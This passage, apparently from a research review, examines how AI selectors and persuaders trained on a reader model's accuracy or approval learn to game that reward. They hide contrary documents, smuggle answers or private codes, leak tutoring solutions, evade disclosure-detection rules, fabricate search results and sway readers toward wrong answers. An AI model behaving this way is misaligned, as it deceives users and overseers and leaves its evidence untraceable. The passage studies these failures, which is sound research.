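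Instructions change the result greatly, sometimes for the worse. Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or abstain. The model's rate of adopting false answers about the earlier events rose from 42.7 to 74.8 per cent, because the same instruction also gave the passage priority over the model's memory. The model also did worse with true passages, mainly because it abstained more. Warning it that passages might mislead and telling it to put its own knowledge first reversed most of these effects. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 followed the context 94.6 per cent of the time even on facts it was sure of, while a Gemini model did so only 11.8 per cent of the time when told to use its own knowledge.

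To answer the museum question, the reader needs to weigh one document against another. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested this in *What Counts as Evidence?* with 500 scenarios in which sources disagreed. They changed one feature at a time, such as which source had been more accurate in the past, and measured how many percentage points the model's choices moved.

| Model | Source's record | Timing of events | Independence of reports | Order in the text |
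|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.3 | 87.0 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 58.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 25.3 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 68.2 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.4 | −8.2 |

When asked directly, all six models identified the source with the better record at least 98 per cent of the time, but how often they used that knowledge ranged from never to always. GPT-6 Sol almost always followed both the record and the timing, and would probably answer "Xu" from all five museum articles. A selector trained with it would gain little by hiding the old articles. Yet GPT-6 Sol's choices barely changed when the reports came from the same original observation instead of separate ones, perhaps because it had already decided based on the sources' records.

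The newest readers are better in some respects, but not uniformly. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed models worked examples of a false scientific rule instead of documents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real-world answer in 55 per cent of the cases where it followed either the false rule or the real one. For five other recent models, the figure was 14 to 45 per cent.

When the reader weighs evidence better, hiding outdated documents earns less reward. But even a reader that weighs evidence perfectly can't undo a one-sided selection, because it can't weigh articles it never sees.

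### Passages that help one reader and not another

If readers have different weaknesses, the best context should depend on the reader. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of a passage *d* for a model *L* on question *q* as

*u*(*d*; *L*, *q*) = accuracy of *L* with *d* − accuracy of *L* with no passage

A passage is useful to a model if this value is positive. The definition is an accuracy reward for a single passage, so no passage counts as useful to a model that already knows the answer. The paper notes that a passage might still help users check that answer.

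The researchers labelled the useful passages for four open models and compared them with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the percentages of correct answers for three of the models were:

| What the model reads | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2 | 24.7 | 34.5 |
| All 20 search results | 58.1 | 58.4 | 64.1 |
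| Human-marked passages | 70.5 | 67.3 | 73.6 |
| Search results useful to that model | 76.2 | 74.6 | 78.4 |

Dropping the other search results raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points. No selector could do this well in practice, because the labels come from trying each passage and checking the reply against the known answer. But the table shows how much a selector rewarded for accuracy could gain by leaving search results out.

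Each model did best with its own useful passages, usually second best with the human-marked ones, and worst with passages chosen for another model. On two of the three question sets, only about half of the human-marked passages were useful to a given model. Some of the rest were unnecessary because the model could answer without them. Others contained the answer but did not help. The model tended to predict the wording of these less well, which suggests that it had trouble understanding them.

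This seems to conflict with s3, which helped new readers as much as its training reader, but s3's gain came mostly from finding documents. Supplying a missing fact helps nearly any reader, whereas the benefit of choosing among documents already found depends more on the reader's habits. *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It found that search models trained on a language model's own judgements of which passages were useful worked better than those trained on labels from a reader's answer scores.

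A passage that misleads a model may still help people. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected Reddit posts about claims by US presidential candidates. They called a post misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict on the claim. Such posts rarely contained outright falsehoods and usually misled through framing or omission. In one case, the claim and the post were about different years, and the model treated them as contradictory.

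All eight models in the study scored below 50 per cent on true-or-false verdicts when they saw only misleading posts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 74.5 per cent with no documents to 36.0 per cent with these posts. In a small comparison using a mixture of helpful and misleading posts, two people with little political knowledge did better with the posts than without them, and two experts did well either way. A selector rewarded for these models' accuracy would learn to remove posts that a person could have read without harm. The remaining posts would then be a poor guide to the evidence for anyone checking the answer.

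### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to test whether an accuracy reward teaches a selector to drop true passages that contradict its answer. The indirect evidence is mixed. The gain from dropping search results shows that the incentive can be large, but in s3 it was close to zero. Training may also fail to find the best policy. *LODESTAR* (2026), which studies frozen readers given misleading passages, describes a trained selection policy that ended up largely following the original search ranking.

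Liang and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem in the reward itself. Their selector loses points if the reader gives a wrong answer to a question that it gets right after reading everything. Leaving out the other terms, the reward is

*R* = α*C* − β*C*_all(1 − *C*)

where *C* is 1 if the answer from the selected text is correct, *C*_all is 1 if the answer from the full text is correct, and α and β are weights. In the example with 100 questions, sending the full pool every time earns an average of 0.70α. Sending one-sided contexts every time earns 0.80α − 0.14β, because the penalty applies to the 14 spoiled answers. The one-sided policy therefore stops paying once β is more than about 0.71α.

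The penalty protects only answers that the reader would have got right from the full pool. The reader gets the museum question wrong from that pool, so the penalty would not stop the selector from hiding the old museum articles. It also requires running the reader a second time, on the full pool, for each training question. The full reward also includes a term for evidence coverage, so this system cannot show what an accuracy reward would do alone.

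A direct test would need pools in which some true documents contradict the correct answer and others contradict a tempting wrong one. Researchers could train the same selector twice, rewarding only accuracy, once with a reader that compares dates and once with a reader that counts articles. If the argument here is right, the selector trained with the article-counting reader should learn to drop far more contrary documents than the other, and should also drop them on new questions where they are right.

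## Contexts that carry the answer instead of the evidence

In the museum example, the selector inferred that Xu was the director and withheld articles that named Young. A selector that writes its own text can just write "Xu" for the reader. An accuracy reward scores this as highly as good evidence, as the note about the vacuum cleaner's battery showed. Researchers first found the problem in systems whose selectors could not write text and had to pass on the answer in code.

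### A code made of first and last words

In the late 2010s, researchers tried to make text classifiers explain their decisions by splitting them into two models. A selector picked a few words, called the rationale, from a text, and a reader classified the text from those words alone, so the rationale was supposed to explain the reader's decision. Researchers usually trained the two models together to make the reader's classification correct.

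*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes how this can fail. Suppose every text is labeled 0 or 1, and the selector can determine the label from the full text. It sends only the first word if the label is 0 and only the last word if the label is 1. The reader receives blanks in place of the missing words, so it can classify every text correctly from the word's position, whatever the word is.

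Something close to this happened with a beer review that described a cloudy, yellowish drink that looked like swamp water. A selector that had predicted the label before choosing its words sent the reader a full stop, "looks", and "no" twice. According to the paper, predicting the label first makes codes more likely because the selector then only has to transmit its prediction.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, measured such codes using images of handwritten digits. They compared four methods of training a selector to pick out the important pixels. Three trained the reader together with the selector, while the fourth, their own REAL-X, trained the reader on random sets of pixels. They then showed each selector's choices to an independent reader that had also been trained only on random sets.

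| Method | Accuracy with its own reader | Accuracy with the independent reader |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (joint training) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE (joint training) | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X (joint training) | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X (separate training) | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96 per cent accuracy by sending a single pixel from each image, because its own reader had learned which pixel stood for which digit. The shade of one pixel is little evidence of which digit an image shows, and the independent reader did barely better than guessing.

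The results were similar for chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75 per cent with its own reader to 54 per cent with the independent one. Two radiologists ranked the four methods by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis and put REAL-X first almost every time.

A selector can encode the answer in its choice of items even when it has few options. Jethani and colleagues prove that selecting one item is enough if the full input determines the answer and there are at least as many items to choose from as there are possible answers. A selector that passes on three of twelve reviews can choose between 220 different contexts, and a yes-or-no question needs only two. It could therefore send the answer using only genuine reviews, if the reader had learned what each combination meant.

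### Why joint training allows codes and a frozen reader blocks them

When both models train together, the reader learns from whatever the selector sends. If the selector happens to send a text's first word slightly more often when the label is 0, the reader can use that difference to classify more texts correctly. The selector then gets more reward by making the difference larger, so a code can develop without either model intending it.

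Once a convention exists, it is hard to leave. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) illustrates this with a two-sentence text in which sentence 1 is the better evidence. The table shows the error that both models try to reduce.

| | Reader used to sentence 1 | Reader used to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector sends sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector sends sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

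If the models start with sentence 2, neither can improve by changing alone. Training that follows small improvements also stays at sentence 2, because the error rises before it falls. Let *q* be the share of texts for which the selector sends sentence 1. The average error is 20 − 19*q* for a reader used to sentence 1 and 2 + 8*q* for a reader used to sentence 2. A reader that always adapts gets the smaller of the two, which rises from 2 when *q* is 0 to about 7.3 when *q* is two-thirds, then falls to 1 when *q* is 1. The paper studies poor evidence rather than codes, but the same mechanism would keep the models using a code.

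Joint training also lets the selector do part of the reasoning itself and withhold the evidence it used. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. A heart scan is the most useful evidence when a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin result, but a chest X-ray may be better when the result is normal. A selector can read the result and send only the appropriate image, because the reader can infer the result from which image arrives. In simulated data with this structure, the jointly trained systems passed on the deciding variable in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases, while REAL-X passed it on in every case.

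A frozen reader cannot learn a private code. If the selector sends it the first word of a review, the reader responds to that word as it was trained to, so the selector gains nothing from choosing a meaningless word. Although the selector cannot teach the reader new habits, it can still discover existing ones, such as giving more weight to text at the start of a context.

However, English is a code that both models already share, even when the reader is frozen, so a sentence like "The battery does not last" can pass on the answer without any joint training. Freezing the reader therefore blocks the strange codes, which an auditor might notice, but still allows the simplest method, which is to state the answer in English.

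### Answers disguised as evidence

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, conclude that a strong enough selector can decide the answer itself and use the reader only to repeat it. In their simplest example, the selector sends the first word of a film review it classifies as positive and the first two words of one it classifies as negative.

They then disguise the same selector by having it send the three most positive or three most negative words in the review, depending on what it has already decided. Suppose a review calls a film slow, clumsy and dull, but also moving, funny and beautiful. A selector that has decided on "positive" sends "moving, funny, beautiful". This looks like a sensible selection, but the words don't show how the selector reached its decision.

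Unlike the code with one or two words, this version would work on a frozen reader, because anyone who knows English would take the three words as praise. It is also cherry-picking, so the two problems overlap. The selector that hid the articles naming Young was also passing its answer, through genuine documents.

Longer selections do not necessarily help. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could send all the relevant evidence along with its original cue, and the reader could still use only the cue. The extra evidence would then make the arrangement look more legitimate. They argue that a selector should act as an "unbiased evidence collector" and leave the decision to the reader. They add that nobody can confirm that a selector does this without understanding how it chooses.

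Their experiments suggest how hard that is. In one, they replaced single words in film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". When the system's verdict stayed the same, the selection still changed in 34 per cent of cases for one system and 23 per cent for another. In a small study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten of a selector's choices and then tried to match selections to sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about the same as guessing. This shows that the selectors were unpredictable, but not that they were sending codes.

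### *Thinking as Compression*: measuring answer passing

*Thinking as Compression* (2026) provides the clearest measurement with modern language models. It takes the thoughts a reasoning model writes before answering and uses them as context for another model. A "thinker" reads a question and a set of documents, then writes its thoughts within a length limit. A frozen "answerer" sees only the question and those thoughts.

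The researchers trained the thinker with GRPO on 3,000 questions from four public collections, asking it to shorten the documents to a quarter or an eighth of their length. The reward was

*R* = *H* × (0.05*F* + 0.95*U* × *B*)

*U* measures how well the answerer's reply matches the known answer, with partial credit for shared words. *B* is 1 if the text is within the length limit and falls to 0 as it gets longer. *F* is 1 if the text has the required format. *H* is 0 if a rule detects that the thinker took a shortcut, such as disclosing the answer, and 1 otherwise. A context caught by this rule therefore scores 0, while a well-formed context that leads to a completely wrong answer still scores 0.05.

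The researchers removed one part at a time and retrained the thinker to find out what each part did. The limit was an eighth of the original length.

| Reward | Exact answers | Word overlap with the correct answer (F1) | Length, % of original | Contexts with a detected shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51.79% | 65.42 | 9.9 | 0.88% |
| Without *U* (usefulness) | 30.25% | 41.40 | 6.6 | 1.17% |
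| Without *B* (length) | 58.25% | 71.78 | 36.2 | 1.95% |
| Without *H* (the rule) | 61.72% | 73.54 | 10.3 | 71.67% |

Without the rule, most contexts contained the answer or a similar shortcut, so the accuracy reward clearly favours passing on the answer when nothing prevents it. The thinker's prompt included an instruction not to state a final answer. The ablation removed only a reward term, so this instruction presumably stayed in place and had little effect by itself.

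But the share of exact answers rose by almost ten points without the rule, so the answers the thinker passed on were right more often than those the answerer reached from the permitted contexts. Some of this gain may come from wording, because an exact match requires the expected phrase and a thinker can learn which phrases the collections use. But word overlap also rose by eight points, so wording is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

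The paper also doesn't report how often the thinker disclosed answers before training. The thinker may have disclosed them often from the start, since reasoning models normally work towards an answer. The ablation therefore shows that the reward either allows or encourages disclosure, but not which.

*Less Is More* (2025) uses a similar reward. It trains a model to write summaries for a frozen reader and rewards it mainly when the reader's answer exactly matches the known one. The same incentive exists wherever a selector can write freely and is rewarded for the reader's accuracy.

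### A tutor that gives away the solution

An experiment on tutoring does include a measurement from before training. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to tutor a simulated student, a frozen language model, in mathematics. The student answered using the tutor's messages as context, although the tutor wrote these messages instead of choosing from a pool of documents.

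After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts. The researchers subtracted a penalty, λ, if other models judged that the tutor had given away the solution or taught badly. A separate judge then counted how often the tutor gave away the solution on new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
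|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Here training on accuracy alone tripled the rate of leaks. With the penalty at λ = 1.25, the tutor kept four-fifths of the gain and leaked the solution about a sixth as often. This shows that much of the improvement didn't depend on leaks the judge could detect.

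If the student always copies a leaked solution, a detected leak earns a reward of 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty. At λ = 0.5, leaking still raises the expected reward on any problem that the student would otherwise solve less than half the time. When λ is 1 or more, a detected leak never raises it. Some leaks remained even then, perhaps because training was imperfect or because the judges used in training missed leaks that the separate judge caught.

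### What a disclosure rule can miss

*Thinking as Compression* describes its rule only as "rule-based" and gives direct disclosure of the answer as an example of what the rule detects. The paper does not explain how the rule recognizes disclosure, or whether the 0.88 per cent in the ablation comes from the same rule. If it does, that figure measures only how often the trained thinker triggered the rule, and the thinker could have passed on the answer much more often.

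The paper's examples suggest that the trained thinker's contexts can contain the answer itself. One question is which of two films came out earlier, *13 at a Table* or *São Paulo, Sociedade Anônima*. The context gives the years, 2004 and 1965, but also includes the conclusion that *São Paulo, Sociedade Anônima* "came out earlier". Another question is whether a musician called Calvin wishes to become more popular. The context describes his career and his hopes for a larger fanbase, along with the inference that "he wants to become more popular". In both cases the answerer only has to repeat the conclusion.

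A stricter rule that rejected every context containing the correct answer would also reject some evidence. For example, when a question asks for the date on which Gina launched an advertising campaign, the evidence is a sentence containing that date. A rule that rejected only contexts with phrases such as "the answer is" would accept that sentence, but it would also accept the conclusion about the films.

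*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) defines disclosure more broadly, counting three things as leaks: stating the answer, giving the decisive calculation, and narrowing the search until the learner has no key step left to work out. A rule that searches only for the answer would miss the last two. In the experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, tutors trained with little or no penalty used fragments such as "2+3=?", which do not state the result.

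Training tends to find such gaps. In the ablation, average word overlap was 73.5 without the rule and 65.4 with it. As a rough estimate, if the rule catches a certain way of hinting at the answer with probability *d*, hinting earns more than the permitted contexts whenever

(1 − *d*) × 73.5 > 65.4

which means whenever *d* is below about 11 per cent. Plain statements that the rule nearly always catches would disappear, while wordings that it nearly always misses would become more common. The paper's training curves show that the rule caught many contexts early on and soon caught very few. That would happen if the thinker had stopped passing answers, but also if it had learned to phrase them differently.

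Two other results are consistent with the second explanation. First, the contexts often worked better than the documents they came from. With Llama 3.1 8B, the system gave exact answers to 57.2 per cent of questions from contexts limited to an eighth of the original length, and to 43.5 per cent from the full documents. The contexts could not contain more evidence than the documents, apart from what the thinker remembered from its training, so the thinker must have found and combined some of the facts.

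With Qwen3 8B and contexts limited to a quarter of their original length, exact answers rose from 39.3 to 68.8 per cent on a collection that requires readers to compare or connect facts from several documents. They fell from 46.4 to 36.5 per cent on real search queries, where one document usually contains the answer. The system therefore gained most where reasoning could replace evidence, although with Llama it improved on both collections.

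For the second result, the researchers gave contexts written by the Qwen3 8B thinker to three new readers, models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters. The three models' word-overlap scores differed by only about two points, compared with twelve when they read contexts from LongLLMLingua, a method that shortens text by deleting parts of it. The researchers take this as a sign that the trained contexts organize evidence in a form any model can use. But as with the trained advisors that helped new readers, the result only rules out a private code, and the contexts could still be stating the answer plainly.

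### Invented search results

In the cases so far, the selector passed on answers it had worked out from real documents or problems. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a model that invented the evidence as well. The system, KG-R1, answers questions by querying a knowledge graph. One model writes the queries, reads the results and gives the final answer, so it is both selector and reader.

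The model earned part of its reward for correct answers and another part, for retrieval, if a correct name appeared anywhere in the retrieved text. When the researchers trained the system with PPO instead of their usual version of GRPO, the model began to write its own "retrieved" results in the knowledge graph server's format.

When asked who directed the film *Inception*, the normal system sent a query, received the name Christopher Nolan and gave it as the answer. The PPO version wrote a query and then a false result that listed Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. It answered that Nolan had directed the film with the other four as co-directors. A long list is an easy way to earn this kind of retrieval reward, because only one name on it has to be right.

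According to the paper, PPO's score-predicting network could not distinguish the invented results from real ones. Accuracy fell from 82.8 to 59.6 per cent on one set of questions and from 65.3 to 35.7 per cent on a harder one. PPO is not responsible for the whole drop, because the PPO run also lacked the rewards for individual steps. Removing those rewards while keeping GRPO lowered accuracy to 69.3 and 52.0 per cent.

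This is worse than stating the answer plainly, because the invented text looks like a search result. Someone reading the record of the run would think that a database had named Obama as a director. In a system with a separate reader, the reader would have no reason to doubt it either. A reward for evidence therefore needs some guarantee of where the evidence came from. The developer could prevent this particular trick by having the software keep the server's text separate from the model's and reward only the server's.

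### Whether a correct answer is enough

A defender of answer passing can reply that users want correct answers, and that the system without the rule gave more of them. The shopper asked whether the battery lasts half an hour and may not want to read reviews. Answer passing is also consistent with the theory of persuasion, in which a bare recommendation can give a Bayesian reader the same payoff as full disclosure. If the thinker is better at finding the answer, making the answerer work it out again seems wasteful.

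This argument is reasonable when the selector is reliable and a mistake does little harm. It also suggests that the second model is unnecessary, since a developer who only wants the thinker's answer could ask the thinker for it and save the cost of running the answerer.

Developers usually add a reader model because they expect it to contribute something, often because it is larger and more capable than the selector. If the selector passes along its own answer and the reader repeats it, the selector's ability limits the system. As with one-sided contexts, the reader's agreement is also no longer evidence that the answer is right, and an outsider who sees both models give the same answer might trust it too much.

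The figures from *Thinking as Compression* give a rough idea of how many errors checking would have to catch to make up for the lost accuracy. By exact match, about 38 of 100 answers were wrong without the rule and 48 with it. Suppose a person or another model can catch some wrong answers when the context contains evidence, but none when it contains only an answer. If checking catches more than about a fifth of the wrong answers under the rule, fewer mistakes go unnoticed than without it, though the system still gives fewer correct answers. Catching that many seems achievable in medicine or law, where someone may check every answer, but not for a shopper who only glances at the reply.

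Traceable sources also matter after a model has answered. If a museum corrects an article or a customer withdraws a review, a developer can find the answers that relied on it only if the contexts included the sources of their claims. The problem is greater for memory writers, whose records may stay in use for months. Someone who later reads the record "Xu is the director" has no date or source to help judge whether it is still true.

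Contexts that pass on the answer may also harm later training. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares worked solutions that a model wrote with and without the correct answer in view. When the answer was visible, 47.4 per cent of the solutions stated it within the first fifth of the text, against 26.6 per cent when it was hidden. Models trained on the solutions written with the answer in view did worse on new problems. Telling the model that wrote the solutions to derive the answer first removed about two-thirds of the drop in performance. A developer who reuses contexts that pass on the answer as training examples might see a similar effect, though nobody appears to have tested this.

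*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) raises a related concern about models that guess an answer and then check whether it fits. It conjectures that rewarding final answers encourages this, because a correct guess gets the same reward as a derived answer. A selector that guesses correctly likewise gets the same reward as one that reads the pool carefully, and a context containing only the answer doesn't show which it did.

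Even so, stating the answer is not always harmful. The context about the two films gave both release years as well as the conclusion, so a reader could compare 1965 with 2004 for itself. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* makes a similar point about teaching, where the same text can be a leak during an exercise and proper in a worked solution. For a selector, it matters whether the context also includes the evidence and whether the reader uses it, and a rule that forbids answers tests neither.

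Restricting the selector to copying solves part of the problem. The selector in *EffComp* (2026) can only keep or drop sentences from the documents, so it cannot write a conclusion, and anyone can trace each sentence to its source. But its reward for a correct answer is α + (1 − α)(1 − τ), where τ is the share of the text it keeps and α is a fixed weight. If α is 0.8, the reward is 0.98 for keeping 10 per cent of the text and 0.94 for keeping 30 per cent. In the museum example, this reward would favour a single genuine sentence naming Xu, as a bonus for skipped text would, and the reader would have nothing to compare it with.

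## Selectors rewarded for a chosen answer or for approval

A selector rewarded for accuracy can slant or empty the context, but it gets no reward unless the reader's answer is right. Rewards for a chosen answer or for approval lack this safeguard.

Target rewards are easier to set up, because nobody needs to know the correct answers. Perez and colleagues noted that their selectors could learn from questions without answer labels.

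### A sentence for every answer

Each of these selectors quoted sentences in support of one answer option. The researchers tested them mainly on RACE, a set of English reading exams for Chinese students. Teachers had written the wrong options to be plausible. The reader was BERT, an early language model that the researchers had trained to answer such questions.

They built two kinds of selector. A search selector tried every sentence on the reader and kept the one that gave its assigned answer the highest probability. A learned selector was a second BERT model that predicted the reader's response, so it could choose a sentence without running the reader. Neither used reinforcement learning, but both aimed to maximize the quantity a target reward would measure.

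A single sentence could greatly change the reader's confidence in an answer. One question in DREAM, a similar three-option exam based on dialogues, asks what two speakers are talking about: computers in the future, people's imagination, or possible changes in the future. For each option, the selector found a line of dialogue that made the reader assign that option a probability above 99 per cent.

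The researchers then tested the sentences on people, who saw a question, its options and one sentence. They used 100 questions from each exam and collected five responses for each answer option. The table gives the percentage of responses that matched the assigned answer.

| Who chose the sentence | RACE, answer right | RACE, answer wrong | DREAM, answer right | DREAM, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
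| No sentence | 52.5 | 15.8 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
| A person | 75.1 | 30.4 | 84.9 | 33.5 |
| Search selector (larger BERT) | 71.0 | 29.9 | 79.4 | 38.7 |
| Learned selector | 74.6 | 31.1 | 77.3 | 36.3 |

On RACE, the learned selector did best. People chose the answer it supported 74.6 per cent of the time when that answer was right and 31.1 per cent when it was wrong, so right answers were clearly easier to support. But when shown no sentence, people chose a given wrong answer only 15.8 per cent of the time, so a genuine quotation from the passage about doubled how often they chose a wrong answer.

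Much of the gap between 74.6 and 31.1 existed before anyone read a sentence, because people could often guess the right answer from the question and options. Comparing odds accounts for this. On RACE, the learned selector's sentence multiplied the odds of choosing a right answer by about 2.7 and the odds of choosing a wrong one by nearly as much, about 2.4. On DREAM, the figures are about 4.5 and 1.4, so right answers gained much more than wrong ones. These odds are rough because they are calculated from averages, but they suggest that how well true documents protect a reader varies considerably from one pool to another.

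The selectors could mostly mislead people without tricks. Human helpers who picked the strongest sentence for a wrong answer on RACE were about as successful as the learned selector. One passage says that carelessness causes many big fires, but also that a lighted cigarette can start a fire and that a fire can start on its own. When people saw only the sentence one selector had picked, they chose that selector's answer, even when it was wrong.

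Some sentences did exploit the reader's faults. A question about the former name of Yueyang Tower has "Xianmei Tower" and "Sanzui Tower" among its wrong options. The passage mentions only a Xianmei Pavilion and a Sanzui Pavilion nearby, yet the search selectors found a sentence for each option that made the reader choose it. Perez and colleagues judged that neither sentence was evidence for its answer.

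This may explain why the learned selector worked better on people than a search selector aimed at the same BERT reader (42.0 against 38.4 per cent over all RACE options). If a sentence works only because the reader reacts oddly to it, that effect is hard to predict without trying the sentence on the reader. Reinforcement learning probably falls between these two methods. Its selector tries contexts on the reader during training, but on new questions it can use only those of the reader's faults that follow a pattern.

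The learned selector's sentences also persuaded readers it was not trained on. These models chose the assigned answer more than 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, although every selector was most convincing to its own reader.

Copying does limit selectors, to a degree that depends on the pool. In early trials on SQuAD, a collection in which the answer is a phrase from the passage, the selectors could convince the reader only of the correct answer. Some of those passages contain only one plausible answer, such as a single date when the question asks "when", so a selector cannot quote support for a wrong one.

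### Persuaders that write their own text

More recent experiments use reinforcement learning, but their persuaders write arguments instead of selecting documents. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to argue for claims taken from online debates and similar collections. A frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7, and the persuader's reward was the rise in this rating. The persuader had one or three rounds, and the frozen model could ask questions between rounds.

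The table shows the average rise in support before and after training with PPO. GRPO gave similar results.

| Receiver | One round, untrained | One round, trained | Three rounds, untrained | Three rounds, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (training receiver) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

With one message, training the sender barely changed how far it moved the receiver used in training. Over three rounds, training had a larger but still modest effect, and DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, moved the same receiver by 1.27 points. The skill carried over to Mistral, where training increased the sender's effect more than it did on the training receiver. But Mistral was easy to persuade, since even the untrained sender moved it by more than a point.

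*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) gives the persuader information about the reader's objections. Before each turn, the persuader lists three claims an opponent might hold, and a small separate model predicts how strongly the reader agrees with each. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think.

The reader starts out opposed to the claim and reports its view of both the claim and its opposite on a five-point scale, scored from 0 to 4. Han and colleagues combine the two:

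*S* = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) ÷ 8

*S* runs from 0 to 1. Using both statements reduces the effect of a reader that agrees with everything. The reward for a successful turn is the rise in *S* divided by the most it could have risen. Moving the reader from 0.25 to 0.50 earns 0.33, while moving it from 0.75 to 0.875 earns 0.50.

The persuaders had 3 billion parameters and trained against Qwen2.5 7B. Averaged over three collections of claims, three turns of argument raised *S* by these amounts, in percentage points:

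| Persuader | Qwen2.5 7B (training reader) | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| with plain reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| with ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| with plain reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| with ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Both persuaders roughly doubled their effect on the training reader or better, and most of the skill carried over to other readers. The exception is the Qwen persuader against Phi-4. Plain reinforcement learning made it less persuasive than it was without training, and with ToMAP it did about as well as it had at the start. Training against one reader can evidently teach habits that make a persuader less effective on another.

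Information about the reader helped the persuader only after training. The untrained Qwen model's score fell from 8.4 to 8.2 when it was given the predicted objections. After training, the persuader more often looked for common ground, made concessions and answered objections in advance. A selector could use the same information to choose documents that answer a reader's doubts, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

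*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures belief more directly. After each reply, the researchers ask the frozen reader three yes-or-no questions in a temporary copy of the conversation. One asks whether the reader is more open to the proposal than before. They score the response as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", rather than using a written answer. The change in this score since the last turn becomes part of the reward. The rest of the reward depends on the reader's final decision and a judge's score for strategy.

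Their scenarios include healthcare and financial advice. The trained persuader, with 4 billion parameters, won full acceptance in 52.5 per cent of 120 test conversations. The best version trained only on outcomes reached 35.8 per cent, and the best model without training 25.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues report that the skill transfers to unfamiliar readers. Their other two questions are whether the persuader understands the reader's worries and whether it is persuasive, and none of the questions covers whether what it said was true.

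### What changes when the persuader can only select

The persuaders in these three recent experiments could make things up, as could the prosecutor in the Old Bailey experiment. Only the selectors in Perez and colleagues' experiment had to use text someone else had written.

Cheng and You say their framework is about truthful persuasion, but their sender had no documents, and an invented fact would have earned it the same reward as a true one. In one sample conversation, DeepSeek-R1 argues that society stigmatizes physical violence too much compared with other harms. When the receiver asks for statistics, DeepSeek-R1 says a 2017 university study found sentences 30 per cent shorter for psychological abuse, and later that a German school programme reduced a stigma by 40 per cent. The experiment did not check either figure, and the receiver ended up agreeing with the original claim.

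Han and colleagues instruct their persuader to leave out unverified information. Their reward has terms for format, repetition and length, but none for accuracy, so training did not directly reward the persuader for following that instruction.

The gains in these experiments therefore don't predict how well a selector that only copies would do. They show that reinforcement learning can find what sways a frozen reader, and that much of it also works on other readers. How much a copying selector could sway a reader depends on what the pool contains. On RACE, where the wrong answers were designed to look right, a single sentence was often enough to sway the reader.

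### Approval from a judge with a partial view

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, start from a 2024 result by Leon Lang and others about judges who see only part of what an AI system did. Let *J* be the true value of a policy and *J*_obs the value that the judges give it. Their error is then

Δ = *J*_obs − *J*

Suppose the policy that the judges rate highest is worse than the truly best one. Then

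Δ(top-rated) − Δ(best) ≥ *J*(best) − *J*(top-rated)

In words, the judges' error must favour the worse policy by at least as much as it is worse.

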